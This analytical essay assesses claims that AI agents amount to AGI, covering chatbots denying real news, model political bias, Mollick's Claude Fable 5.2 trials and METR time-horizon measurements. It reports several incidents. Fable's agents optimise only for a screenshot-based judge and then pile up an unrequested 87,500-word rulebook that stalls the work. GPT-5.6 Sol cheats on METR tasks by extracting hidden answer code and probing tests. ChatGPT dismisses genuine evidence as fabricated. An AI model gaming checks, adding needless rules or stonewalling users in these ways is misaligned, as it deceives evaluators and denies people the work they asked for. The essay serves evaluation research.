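Lewis Liu is not sceptical of AI in general. He has a doctorate in atomic and laser physics from Oxford, according to CogX's *Dr Lewis Liu*, and founded Eigen Technologies, which used AI to read financial contracts. He now runs Twin-1 AI, according to *Lewis Z Liu*, his City AM author page. Singapore FinTech Festival's *Dr. Lewis Liu* describes the company's products as "ultra-secure digital AI twins" for people in finance, law and consulting. He therefore sells AI for professional work, like many of the start-ups Sequoia wants to encourage, and has a commercial reason to prefer some accounts of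 what AI can do over others.

Liu finds the functional definition useful and thinks Sequoia is right that AI has moved from talking to doing, since AI systems can now mark up contracts and approach sales prospects. He sent the essay to his co-founders to push them to be more ambitious. But he objects to calling these systems AGI, which he argues hides what they can do, damages the field's credibility, and gives people no guidance on how far to trust them. The last charge is a little unfair, since Grady and Huang do warn that agents still fail. Liu also remarks that today's agents aren't "general superintelligence", which Sequoia never claimed.

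Liu quotes Sequoia as saying that Harvey and Legora, two makers of legal AI, "function as associates", and adds that these are Sequoia's exact phrases. The version of Sequoia's essay online in August 2026 has "Harvey's agents function as an Associate" and does not mention Legora. Sequoia may have edited the list after publication, or Liu may have misremembered it. His other quotations from the list, about Juicebox and OpenEvidence, match, and his argument does not depend on Legora.

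### The Greenland trial

Liu's first objection comes from his own use of AI during the dispute over American demands to take control of Greenland, a Danish territory. For help understanding the fast-moving crisis, he gave a screenshot of its Wikipedia page to several tools, including ChatGPT 5.2 with its thinking and research settings at maximum. Every model responded that the crisis was fabricated or impossible. When he cited real news reports, ChatGPT replied that he should "relax" and that "this is not a real crisis". Liu concludes that AI cannot handle out-of-distribution situations, meaning those unlike anything in a model's training data. In his view, the models had learned the traditional norms of the Western alliance so thoroughly that they could not treat a breach as real.

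A more mundane possible explanation is that the chatbot didn't search the web. Developers stop collecting training text at a date called the training cutoff, so the model contains nothing about later events. To answer a question about this morning's news, a chatbot has to search the web and add what it finds to the model's input. Searching takes time and costs money, so chatbots don't do it for every question. A routing system predicts from the wording and context whether a search is needed, and the prediction can be wrong.

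An earlier case shows how much depends on that guess. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reports that WIRED put the same question about the raid to several chatbots that morning, using the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." The version WIRED used had a training cutoff in September 2024. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* reports that the search service Perplexity also denied the raid, but Claude and Google got it right.

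Two days after ChatGPT answered WIRED's question incorrectly, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked it the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. The cutoff alone would not explain this change. In CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), the researchers argue that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the fault lay in inconsistent decisions about when to search, which they call a product defect.

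This only partly fits Liu's case. He says he had the research setting at maximum, so ChatGPT presumably did search, and he also gave it evidence himself. If it read the news reports and still denied the crisis, that is a much worse failure than not searching. But Liu published no transcript, and he does not give his prompts, name the other models, or say how many attempts he made or whether any of the tools ran a search.

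A better-documented case from that spring suggests that the worse kind of failure does happen. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a post on the personal blog In That Howling Infinite, presents a long conversation from around April 2026 in which ChatGPT maintained that Maduro was still in power. When ChatGPT asked for an actual article to examine, the blogger pasted in a BBC report. ChatGPT called it "fabricated or corrupted", partly because spaces were missing from the byline, which often happens when text is copied from a web page. The blogger doesn't give the model's version, but more than three months had passed since the raid, and the text of the report was in the conversation.

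By Sequoia's own standard, this is a failure of iteration, because ChatGPT used each new piece of evidence to defend its mistake. The chat format may make this worse. A model's input includes the conversation so far, so once its first reply has denied an event, its later replies continue a text in which the event didn't happen. Starting a new conversation might well have helped Liu more than arguing did.

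Some doubt was still reasonable, because anyone can fake a screenshot of Wikipedia, and propagandists could easily exploit a chatbot that believed every screenshot. A person returning from a year at an Antarctic base might also doubt the news about Greenland, but would then check it. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that chatbots did surprisingly well on a test of 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had recently spread.

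Liu's word "cannot" is too strong in any case. In February, a month after his column, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, ran the sort of test his trial calls for. On each of 14 days they had a model write 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reports in six languages, and they put all 2,100 to six chatbots with web search. All the events happened after the models' training cutoffs. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. The models tested without search scored only 51–61%. More than 70% of the errors came from failing to find the right source, and a model that did find it nearly always extracted the right answer.

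Those scores somewhat overstate the chatbots' ability. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options on a later day's questions, accuracy fell by 16–17% on average. BBC articles are also easy to find online. And answering questions about a host city or a number of detainees doesn't require a model to accept that one ally has threatened another. But the results do show that models can take in events they were not trained on.

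In the same experiment, Suzgun and colleagues found the opposite weakness. They altered some questions to include a subtle false premise, the kind of detail a user might misremember. Models that had scored 88–96% on sound questions dropped to between 19% and 70%, and they accepted the invented fact up to 64% of the time. One guess is that chatbots accept small falsehoods and doubt large truths for the same reason, which is that they may rely on how plausible a claim sounds when they should check its source. If so, Liu has identified a real problem, because a model that judges by plausibility will do worst when something implausible happens, which is when a policymaker most needs help.

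Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the Greenland trial with a later model. A rerun would be easy, but the crisis may now be in the training data, so a fair test would need a new unexpected event that the model hasn't been trained on.

### Models and their makers

Liu's second objection is that language models reflect the beliefs of the people who build them. He cites "a Nature article published two weeks ago". *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, by Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), appeared on 7 January in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, a specialist journal from *Nature*'s publisher, not in *Nature* itself. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had already posted a preprint under the same title in October 2024.

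Earlier researchers mostly gave models political questionnaires, but the answers shift with the wording, and few users talk to a chatbot that way. Buyl and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, without hinting at the purpose. In a new conversation, they gave each model its own description and asked it to rate how positively the description portrayed the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They did this in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. To find patterns, they tagged every person with political positions, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each of 61 tags.

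The biggest pattern, which ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7% of the variation between combinations of model and language. Models answering in Western languages were towards the progressive end. American models answering in English were more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese, which were more positive about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Among American models, Google's Gemini favoured people associated with progressive causes, while Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, favoured people associated with national sovereignty.

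Liu reports the direction of these results correctly but exaggerates them. He writes that Chinese models were "extremely favorable" towards the People's Republic and Western ones "deeply unfavorable". Buyl and colleagues stress that all their analyses are comparative, so they can show that one group of models was more favorable than another, but not that either was deeply unfavorable. Liu also omits a result that complicates his account of Grok and a right-wing agenda. In the same analysis, the models from OpenAI and Anthropic were close to Grok, and Meta's were close to Gemini. That grouping would be unexpected if models simply mirrored their owners' politics.

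Buyl and colleagues also did not try to find out why the models differ. The training data could cause differences without the laboratory intending it. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue from six studies that governments which control their press already influence models in this way. The user may also affect a model's answers. In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026) tested whether 21 models changed their judgments of Brazilian political statements when the user appeared to be on the left or the right, and concluded that they did. If a model adapts to its user in this way, it does not have a fixed ideology inherited from its maker.

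The models in the main study were also old by the time Liu cited it. Buyl and colleagues collected the answers between 11 November and 12 December 2024, from systems such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 1.5. None of these systems is the kind of agent Sequoia had in mind.

Even if the newer models are just as slanted, Liu's argument needs a further premise, which he states with some hesitation: "Claims of AGI assume neutrality; or at least it should." This premise is doubtful, because people are the standard for general intelligence in nearly every definition, and people are not politically neutral. A conservative and a socialist can both find the bug in a program or a good candidate for a job. If general intelligence required neutrality, people would not have it. Buyl and colleagues would presumably reject the premise too, because they doubt that a neutral position exists, and they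 warn readers not to take their results as an accusation that models are "biased".

The part of the objection that still holds is about trust. The prejudices of a thousand different recruiters partly cancel out, but if a thousand companies use the same model to read applications, they all get the same slant, and probably nobody notices. That is a good reason to care which model one uses and to want several on the market, as Buyl and colleagues recommend. They also expect the influence to be limited in technical fields such as engineering, where Sequoia's first example, the coding agent, is used.

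### Variation between runs

The third objection is that generative AI is non-deterministic: the same prompt can produce different outputs. This is true, and mostly deliberate. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. In the standard formula, a token with score z_i has the probability

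P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all the candidate tokens and T, called the temperature, sets how adventurous the draw is. Take two candidates whose scores differ by 2. At a temperature of 1, the better one comes up 88% of the time. At 0.5 it comes up 98% of the time, and as T approaches zero the software nearly always picks it. One unusual draw early in an answer changes the input for everything after it, so two runs can drift far apart. Even near zero, small rounding differences between computers can tip a close call. An agent has further sources of variation, because web pages change and a routing system may search on one run and not on the next.

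Liu grants that some variation is welcome. In his example, a person ordering a shirt online knows that the size is fixed and the pattern is a matter of taste. He says that even the latest models treat fixed facts as open to invention, and he infers that they lack metacognition, or awareness of their own thinking. He gives no example of a model doing this beyond saying "You've seen it".

One case is the question of whether American forces had captured Maduro, the answer to which was fixed by the evening of 3 January. On 5 January ChatGPT answered correctly for the Tow Center, but in a test that Republic World (2026) published the same day, it treated the reports of his capture as speculative. The question was worded differently, but wording shouldn't change the answer.

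This variation counts against reliability, and how much it matters depends on whether anyone can check the result. A programmer whose agent writes five different versions of a function can run the tests and keep one that passes, so the variation helps. Someone asking about a foreign crisis gets one answer and has no test to run. Variation is much less clearly evidence against generality. A pocket calculator gives the same answer every time but isn't general. A doctor may judge the same scan differently on different days, yet no one doubts that the doctor has general intelligence. If an agent were too erratic to rely on for most kinds of task, one could fairly say it lacked those abilities. Liu would need failure rates to show this, and neither he nor Sequoia has them.

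The objection also applies to his own evidence. If the same prompt can produce vastly different outputs, as he says, then one bad afternoon with ChatGPT is weak evidence of how it usually performs.

### Artificial Narrow Intelligence

As remedies, Liu advises companies to choose narrow uses, where bias and unprecedented events are less likely to cause trouble, and to give the AI full, personalised context that specifies what is fixed and what is open. He also recommends rules-based filters and "observer agents" that monitor the other agents and call in a human when something looks wrong. He wants individual users to control their own AI and every decision to be traceable to a human, however many steps back.

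Much of Liu's advice is sensible, and it is close to Sequoia's advice that founders improve their harness, since context and filters are both parts of a harness. It also more or less describes Liu's own product, since Twin-1 AI sells AI built around one professional's knowledge, though that doesn't make the advice wrong.

Liu would call today's systems "Artificial Narrow Intelligence", and he expects them to add trillions of dollars to the world economy. The name fits AlphaGo but not these systems, since by his own account the same kind of AI can redline a contract and write to a sales prospect. He describes a broad system that people would be wise to use narrowly. One can accept all his advice about deployment and still think that Sequoia's "general" describes these systems better than "narrow" does.

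### Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2

Ten months later, Ethan Mollick, a friendlier tester, tried a much stronger system, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, before its launch in November 2026. Mollick studies the effects of AI on work and entrepreneurship at the Wharton School (Wharton, *Ethan Mollick*). In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) says the system is "almost" AGI, which for his purposes means an AI that matches most human experts at "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer". This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and, as he points out, most actual jobs, where using a computer is one task among many.

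Mollick prefers the phrase "Jagged AGI", which he had already applied to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 in April 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted. He writes that by November 2026 the jaggedness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which makes it harder to describe.

Two of the trials went very well. Mollick asked Fable for the most impressive thing he could show his readers, and from that one prompt it made a short film entirely out of code, with a twist at the end. He then asked it to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a games console. As far as he could tell, nobody had published instructions for this. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to colour the keys and read the knob and joystick, and wrote six games that ran on the first try. Unlike the recruiting story, the keyboard project actually happened, and it is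 an example of figuring something out in exactly Sequoia's sense.

The business trial comes closest to hiring an agent. Mollick told Fable to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople about park and water projects before they went out to tender. For the first issues, it read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments. It put the chance of success at 20–40%. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students, and the trial shows that Fable can plan a business. But he stopped the experiment before the newsletter reached any customers, because he worried that it would take their money and give them poor value, so the trial doesn't show whether Fable can run a business. He suspects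 this one would need a few hours of human work a week.

Mollick also asked Fable to recreate, and make enjoyable, a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in Michigan in 1941, with 6,000 pages of reading. Fable built a website covering the 35 major works on the syllabus and annotated them with what Auden had written about them elsewhere. Agents acting as critics and fact-checkers reviewed the text. Mollick, with help from other AI systems, found no major errors in it, and he thinks the work would have taken people months. Yet he called the first version "accurate and joyless", and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable also explained the rhythm of poems very confidently without considering what Auden had said about it. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick complained, but found none of them itself.

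The same thing happened on a larger scale in two further trials, which the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 describes in *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026). In one, Fable produced original research on entrepreneurship. Mollick at first thought it was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student, and in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that it was "actually interesting and useful". But Fable answered every criticism by adding another analysis and never cut anything, so the paper grew to 182 pages.

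In the other, Fable directed teams of agents that built three-dimensional worlds out of code. They made 328 in two days. The quality was uneven, and three teams had independently built a whirlwind of animals, one with reindeer, one with manta rays and one with storks. Mollick told Fable to stop building and polish what it had. According to 新智元, the agents then set up a test in which a panel of AI judges had to prefer each new version to the old one on 12 fixed screenshots. The teams soon learned to improve only what appeared in the screenshots. The lead agent banned this and wrote stricter rules, and every new problem led to another rule. Twelve days later there was a rulebook of 204 sections and 87,500 words that Mollick had never asked for. Getting one world approved took about a day, and output had fallen from hundreds a day to around a dozen.

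To fix this, Mollick had Fable set up a second team as outside consultants. Their report was too long and dense for him to read closely, but output recovered to more than 30 worlds a day with most of the quality checks still in place. He accepts some of the blame because "polish" was a vague instruction. He also says many people would fail a test of general intelligence that disqualified anyone who builds a bureaucracy.

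The joke is fair, but it understates Fable's mistake. Its agents had the persistence that Sequoia values, and worked for days without losing track of what they were doing. They checked their work constantly, but didn't step back and ask whether all the checking still served the person who wanted some nice worlds to look at. This is closer to the gap in self-awareness that Liu complained of than to anything in his Greenland trial, and it is the kind of mistake that wastes more in a longer run.

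Mollick's trials are better evidence than Sequoia's story or Liu's. He quoted several of his prompts, put some of the results online, and reported what went wrong. But he is an enthusiast who chose the tasks himself, tried most of them only once, and was the main judge of the results, including in some fields he doesn't teach. Few readers can repeat the trials cheaply. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) called them a convincing demonstration, but added that using Fable for more than a few minutes was beyond his budget and that he was relying on Mollick's honesty.

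They also give little support to the date of Sequoia's announcement, since Fable 5.2 did not exist in January. In June, *What it feels like to work with Mythos* (Mollick, 2026) described the first public Claude Fable as a very real leap over every model Mollick had used before, presumably including those Grady and Huang were excited about. If a model two steps further on is "almost" AGI by Mollick's definition, the agents of January were some way short of it.

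## How long a task AI agents can complete

The only measurement in Grady and Huang's essay comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley. METR estimates how long a task the leading models can complete, and Sequoia Capital reports that this length is "doubling every ~7 months". Grady and Huang write that if there is one exponential curve to bet on, it is this one. They extend it and expect agents to reliably complete a human expert's day of work by 2028, a year's work by 2034 and a century's work by 2037.

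### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon because it was unclear what a high score on an ordinary AI test meant in practice. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes to do it, that the model succeeds at in 50% of attempts.

To get the human times, METR pays professionals to do the tasks and times them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled people in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as a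 two-hour task.

METR next puts each model in a harness and runs it on the same tasks, six times per task. A program scores each run as a success or a failure, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, the standard tool for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

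where p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes. The number α reflects how strong the model is, and β is how steeply its chances fall each time the task doubles in length. To find a horizon, one sets p to the success rate one wants and solves for t:

t = 2^[(α − ln(p / (1 − p))) / β]

An imaginary model with α = 4 and β = 0.5 has a horizon of 2^8 = 256 minutes, a little over four hours, at a success rate of 50%, where the logarithm is zero. It has an 88% chance of completing a 16-minute task and a 27% chance of completing one of 17 hours. Its horizon drops to about 37 minutes at a success rate of 80% and to 26 seconds at 99%.

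The same model can have a four-hour horizon or a half-hour horizon, depending on how often it has to succeed. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success rates but not for 99%, because measuring that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects the 99% horizon to do the same.

A model with a two-hour horizon tends to succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first tested it. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In their data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures,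 compared with the roughly 60% expected if length alone set a model's chances and each run were independent. Running a failed task again is therefore less useful than a 50% success rate might suggest.

Agents may succeed less often on longer tasks because they can slip at any moment and a longer task gives them more chances to go wrong, or because a longer task is more likely to contain something they can't do at all. Both explanations produce the same success curve. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's individual runs, mainly argues that only repeated runs of the same task can separate them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary of the original paper, METR favoured the idea that agents struggle to string actions together more than they lack the skills for single steps. GPT-5's results suggest that missing skills matter a lot too,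 because an agent that slipped at random would rarely fail the same task six times and pass a similar one six times. Grady and Huang treat longer horizons as a sign of growing persistence, but some of the growth probably comes from models learning to do more things.

### Human time and running time

METR's horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long an agent can run by itself. METR draws this distinction on its website, and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent might finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes, or run all night and achieve nothing.

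The essay doesn't clearly separate human time from agents' running time. Its forecast is in human time, since it refers to tasks that take human experts a day or a year. But the statement that agents can "probably work reliably for ~30 minutes" sounds like running time, and the 31 minutes in the recruiting story is running time. A human recruiter would probably need most of a day for the same search, so by METR's measure the task is several hours long. If agents were reliable only up to 30 minutes of human time, the essay's main example would be far longer than the tasks they could reliably complete.

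### Reworking Sequoia's forecast

Grady and Huang don't give a source for the 30 minutes. It can't be METR's 50% horizon, which was nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 when they wrote. METR's 80% horizon fits much better. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives that figure for GPT-5 as 25 minutes in August 2025, up from a previous best of 20. Another five months of growth at Sequoia's rate would bring it to about 40 minutes, so 30 is close, though perhaps a little low. If the number did come from the 80% horizon, "reliably" means succeeding 80% of the time.

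An eight-hour day is sixteen times as long as 30 minutes, so getting there takes four doublings. At seven months each, that is 28 months, which gives May 2028, as Sequoia says.

The later dates depend on how many hours count as a year. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, uses 2,000 hours for a year of skilled human work. That is 4,000 half-hours, or about twelve doublings, which gives January 2033. A century of such work takes 18.6 doublings and gives November 2036. Counting all 8,760 hours in a calendar year moves the dates to about April 2034 and early 2038. Sequoia's 2034 and 2037 lie between the two sets. Grady and Huang may have started from 40 minutes and counted a day as eight hours but a year as 8,760, since this reproduces all three of Sequoia's dates. If so, they overstated the hours in a working year, but this makes their dates only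 about a year later.

The doubling time matters far more. Seven months is a rounded average over all models since 2019, and METR's estimate is 196 days, or about six and a half months. Using METR's figure makes the projected date for century-long tasks ten months earlier. Progress since 2023 has also been faster than the average. The table starts from 30-minute tasks in mid-January 2026 and uses working hours.

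| Doubling time | Basis | 8 hours | 2,000 hours (a year) | 200,000 hours (a century) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Sequoia's figure | May 2028 | January 2033 | November 2036 |
| 4.3 months (131 days) | Models since 2023, METR's revised tasks | June 2027 | Spring 2030 | September 2032 |
| 3.6 months (109 days) | Models since 2024, METR's original tasks | March 2027 | August 2029 | August 2031 |
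| 2.9 months (89 days) | Models since 2024, METR's revised tasks | January 2027 | December 2028 | July 2030 |

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, four doublings take a little over 14 months instead of 28. Grady and Huang used the long-run average, so their forecast is more modest than one based on the recent data.

The forecast also depends on the required success rate. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a newsletter post from early 2026, predicts that AI agents will complete year-long tasks in 2031, three years earlier than Sequoia does. Both forecasts use METR's data and a seven-month doubling time, but the post starts from the 50% success chart and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. An AI that fails half the time would be of little use to a founder who wants to hand over a year-long project.

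### The measurements during 2026

METR's estimates for models from around the time of the essay and later are below. The figure for Opus 4.6 is the one given in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model and method | Published | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original tasks | August 2025 | 2.3 | 1.1–4.7 |
| GPT-5, revised tasks | January 2026 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 |
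| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | December 2025 | 4.8 | 1.8–21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, revised tasks | January 2026 | 5.3 | 2.8–12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 | 5.3–66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | June 2026 | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs discarded | June 2026 | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | June 2026 | over 270 | none given |

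METR released its revised tasks on 29 January, fifteen days after Sequoia's essay. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. When rescored on the new set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because older models scored lower and newer ones higher, the trend line became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A good part of this apparent acceleration came from changing the test, and METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

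Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a horizon more than twice as long. That would mean a doubling about every two months, though the estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. The low end of its interval, 5.3 hours, equals the central estimate for Opus 4.5, and the high end is twelve times that. The two models attempted the same tasks, so a direct comparison is somewhat more reliable than the intervals suggest. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gives a better reason to believe in the improvement. She counted 19 software tasks that METR expected to take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, but only four reliably.

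On 14 January, the day Sequoia's essay appeared, Cotra's median forecast was that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Seven weeks later she called this much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours, if it could still be measured.

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes nearly every task in the set, METR can tell that its horizon is long but not how long. METR's intervals had always been wide, and from this point its central estimates were not very informative either.

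METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how it counts runs in which the model cheated. In its evaluation of 26 June, METR (2026) reported that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. METR normally counts these runs as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Excluding them leaves almost no data for the longest tasks, and the upper end of the estimate's interval rises to 11,400 hours, or more than five working years.

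METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other test results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI's lawyers had to approve the post, though METR says it changed no conclusions at their request.

An agent that reads the answer key hasn't done the task, so an employer would want to count cheating as a failure. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, in which case the 11.3-hour estimate is too low. The chart can't show whether the best horizon grew at all between February and June, so it's hard to test Sequoia's curve against it.

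*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, is METR's attempt to deal with this. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR added tasks that it expects to take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

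Sequoia was right that AI agents would complete longer tasks, and its date for agents completing a day's work was probably too late, at least for self-contained software tasks. At a 50% success rate, models passed eight hours within weeks of the essay. At 80%, the evidence about late 2026 is indirect. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes an extrapolation that puts the best model at 26.7 hours by 1 September, because that is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work and 177 times Google's.

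### How good the human times are

A chart that measures AI by how long tasks take people depends on accurate human times. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The gap is worst among the long tasks, which matter most for current models. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the other 26.

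There is a practical excuse, since paying several engineers to spend a week each on the same problem is expensive and some of them will fail. But the errors could be large. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons on 29 November, treating the human times as uncertain. METR averages only the successful attempts, and accounting for the failed ones raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as big as the usual difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours could really be anywhere from a little over two hours to about twelve.

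The doubling time hardly changed. It moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because the doubling time depends on the ratio between horizons:

D = Δ × ln 2 / ln(H₂ / H₁)

Here H₁ and H₂ are the best horizons at two dates, and Δ is the time between them. If every human time is too short by the same factor, both horizons are wrong by that factor, so it cancels out. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so an error of that size would shift Sequoia's dates by about eight months, which is tolerable for a forecast that runs to 2037.

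The factor cancels only if the error is the same for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler points out that it might not be, because METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. Those people would have finished sooner than typical professionals, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would be understating the growth. Only METR has the data to check this, and ErnestScribbler has asked for it.

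### Whether equal jumps mean equal progress

METR's logistic formula assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and student ability together. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time, rather than assuming this constant increase.

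The line was nearly straight except between two and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. A task that takes a person 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for the models than one that takes three. A model whose horizon goes from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. Their version predicted results on unseen tasks better than the standard one on all twelve measures they used.

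This mostly affects the older part of the chart. The models in the flat region date from the GPT-4 era and had horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian also say they do not challenge the exponential growth, which METR observed and did not build into its method. They found that METR's horizons, after rescaling, match their own estimates of the models' underlying ability almost perfectly. METR may have measured general skill at these tasks quite well but expressed it in slightly misleading units.

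Their warning about the future is more serious for Sequoia. In their analysis, METR's tasks take up to about 30 hours, and there is no prior reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same trend. Difficulty might level off beyond a few days, or it might rise steeply. A working year is 67 times as long as the longest of those tasks, and a working century nearly 7,000 times as long, so Sequoia's later dates are guesses about task lengths that nobody has measured.

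Gregory Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* takes the doubt further. Lewis argues that no measure of AI has steps of equal size, as the Celsius scale does, so nobody can really say whether AI capability is growing exponentially or stalling. On this view, a model whose horizon has doubled can complete tasks twice as long, but isn't necessarily twice as capable. That seems correct, but Grady and Huang don't need a scale for intelligence, because a founder can plan around the length of task that an agent can complete.

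### Tasks that last a century

Grady and Huang suggest that with a century of work, agents might cross-reference 200,000 clinical trials, mine every customer support ticket ever filed, or rewrite the whole American tax code to make it coherent.

Most of this doesn't count as long work under METR's rules, which define a task as a coherent unit that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and searching for a needle in an enormous haystack is also a short task repeated. Reading 200,000 trials at an hour each would take one person a century of working hours, but 200,000 agents could read them all at once, and the support tickets could be split up the same way. A company with a large enough budget doesn't need to wait until 2037 to do either. The tax code is a much better example of a long task, because a change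 to one rule affects many others and somebody has to keep track of them all.

Cotra doubts that there are many true year-long tasks, meaning ones that can't be divided into smaller tasks. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, because every action depends on the last. A month of software work is easier to divide, and projects that take years nearly always consist of smaller ones. A mathematician's year-long struggle with one conjecture may be an exception. If most large projects can be divided this way, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the pieces. From Sequoia's starting point, 80 hours is a little over seven doublings away. Agents would reach it in spring 2030 if each doubling takes seven months, and in early 2028 if each takes 3.6 months.

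Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, since people on a big project benefit from understanding the whole of it. Dividing a six-month project into parts that workers can do without that understanding might itself take two months. Mollick's agents, whose rulebook grew to 87,500 words, show how badly management by AI can go. But if Cotra is even partly right, the far end of Sequoia's curve has little practical meaning. It matters instead whether agents can pass work to each other without losing its purpose, which METR's horizon was never designed to measure.

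### What a long horizon says about generality

METR specifies much of what Sequoia's definition of AGI leaves out: a list of tasks, a scoring rule, a success rate and a limit on each agent's resources. These are more or less the items that Majumdar says anyone must state before calling a system AGI. METR also tests a model together with a harness, sometimes Claude Code itself, which is what Grady and Huang mean by an agent. But nearly all the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

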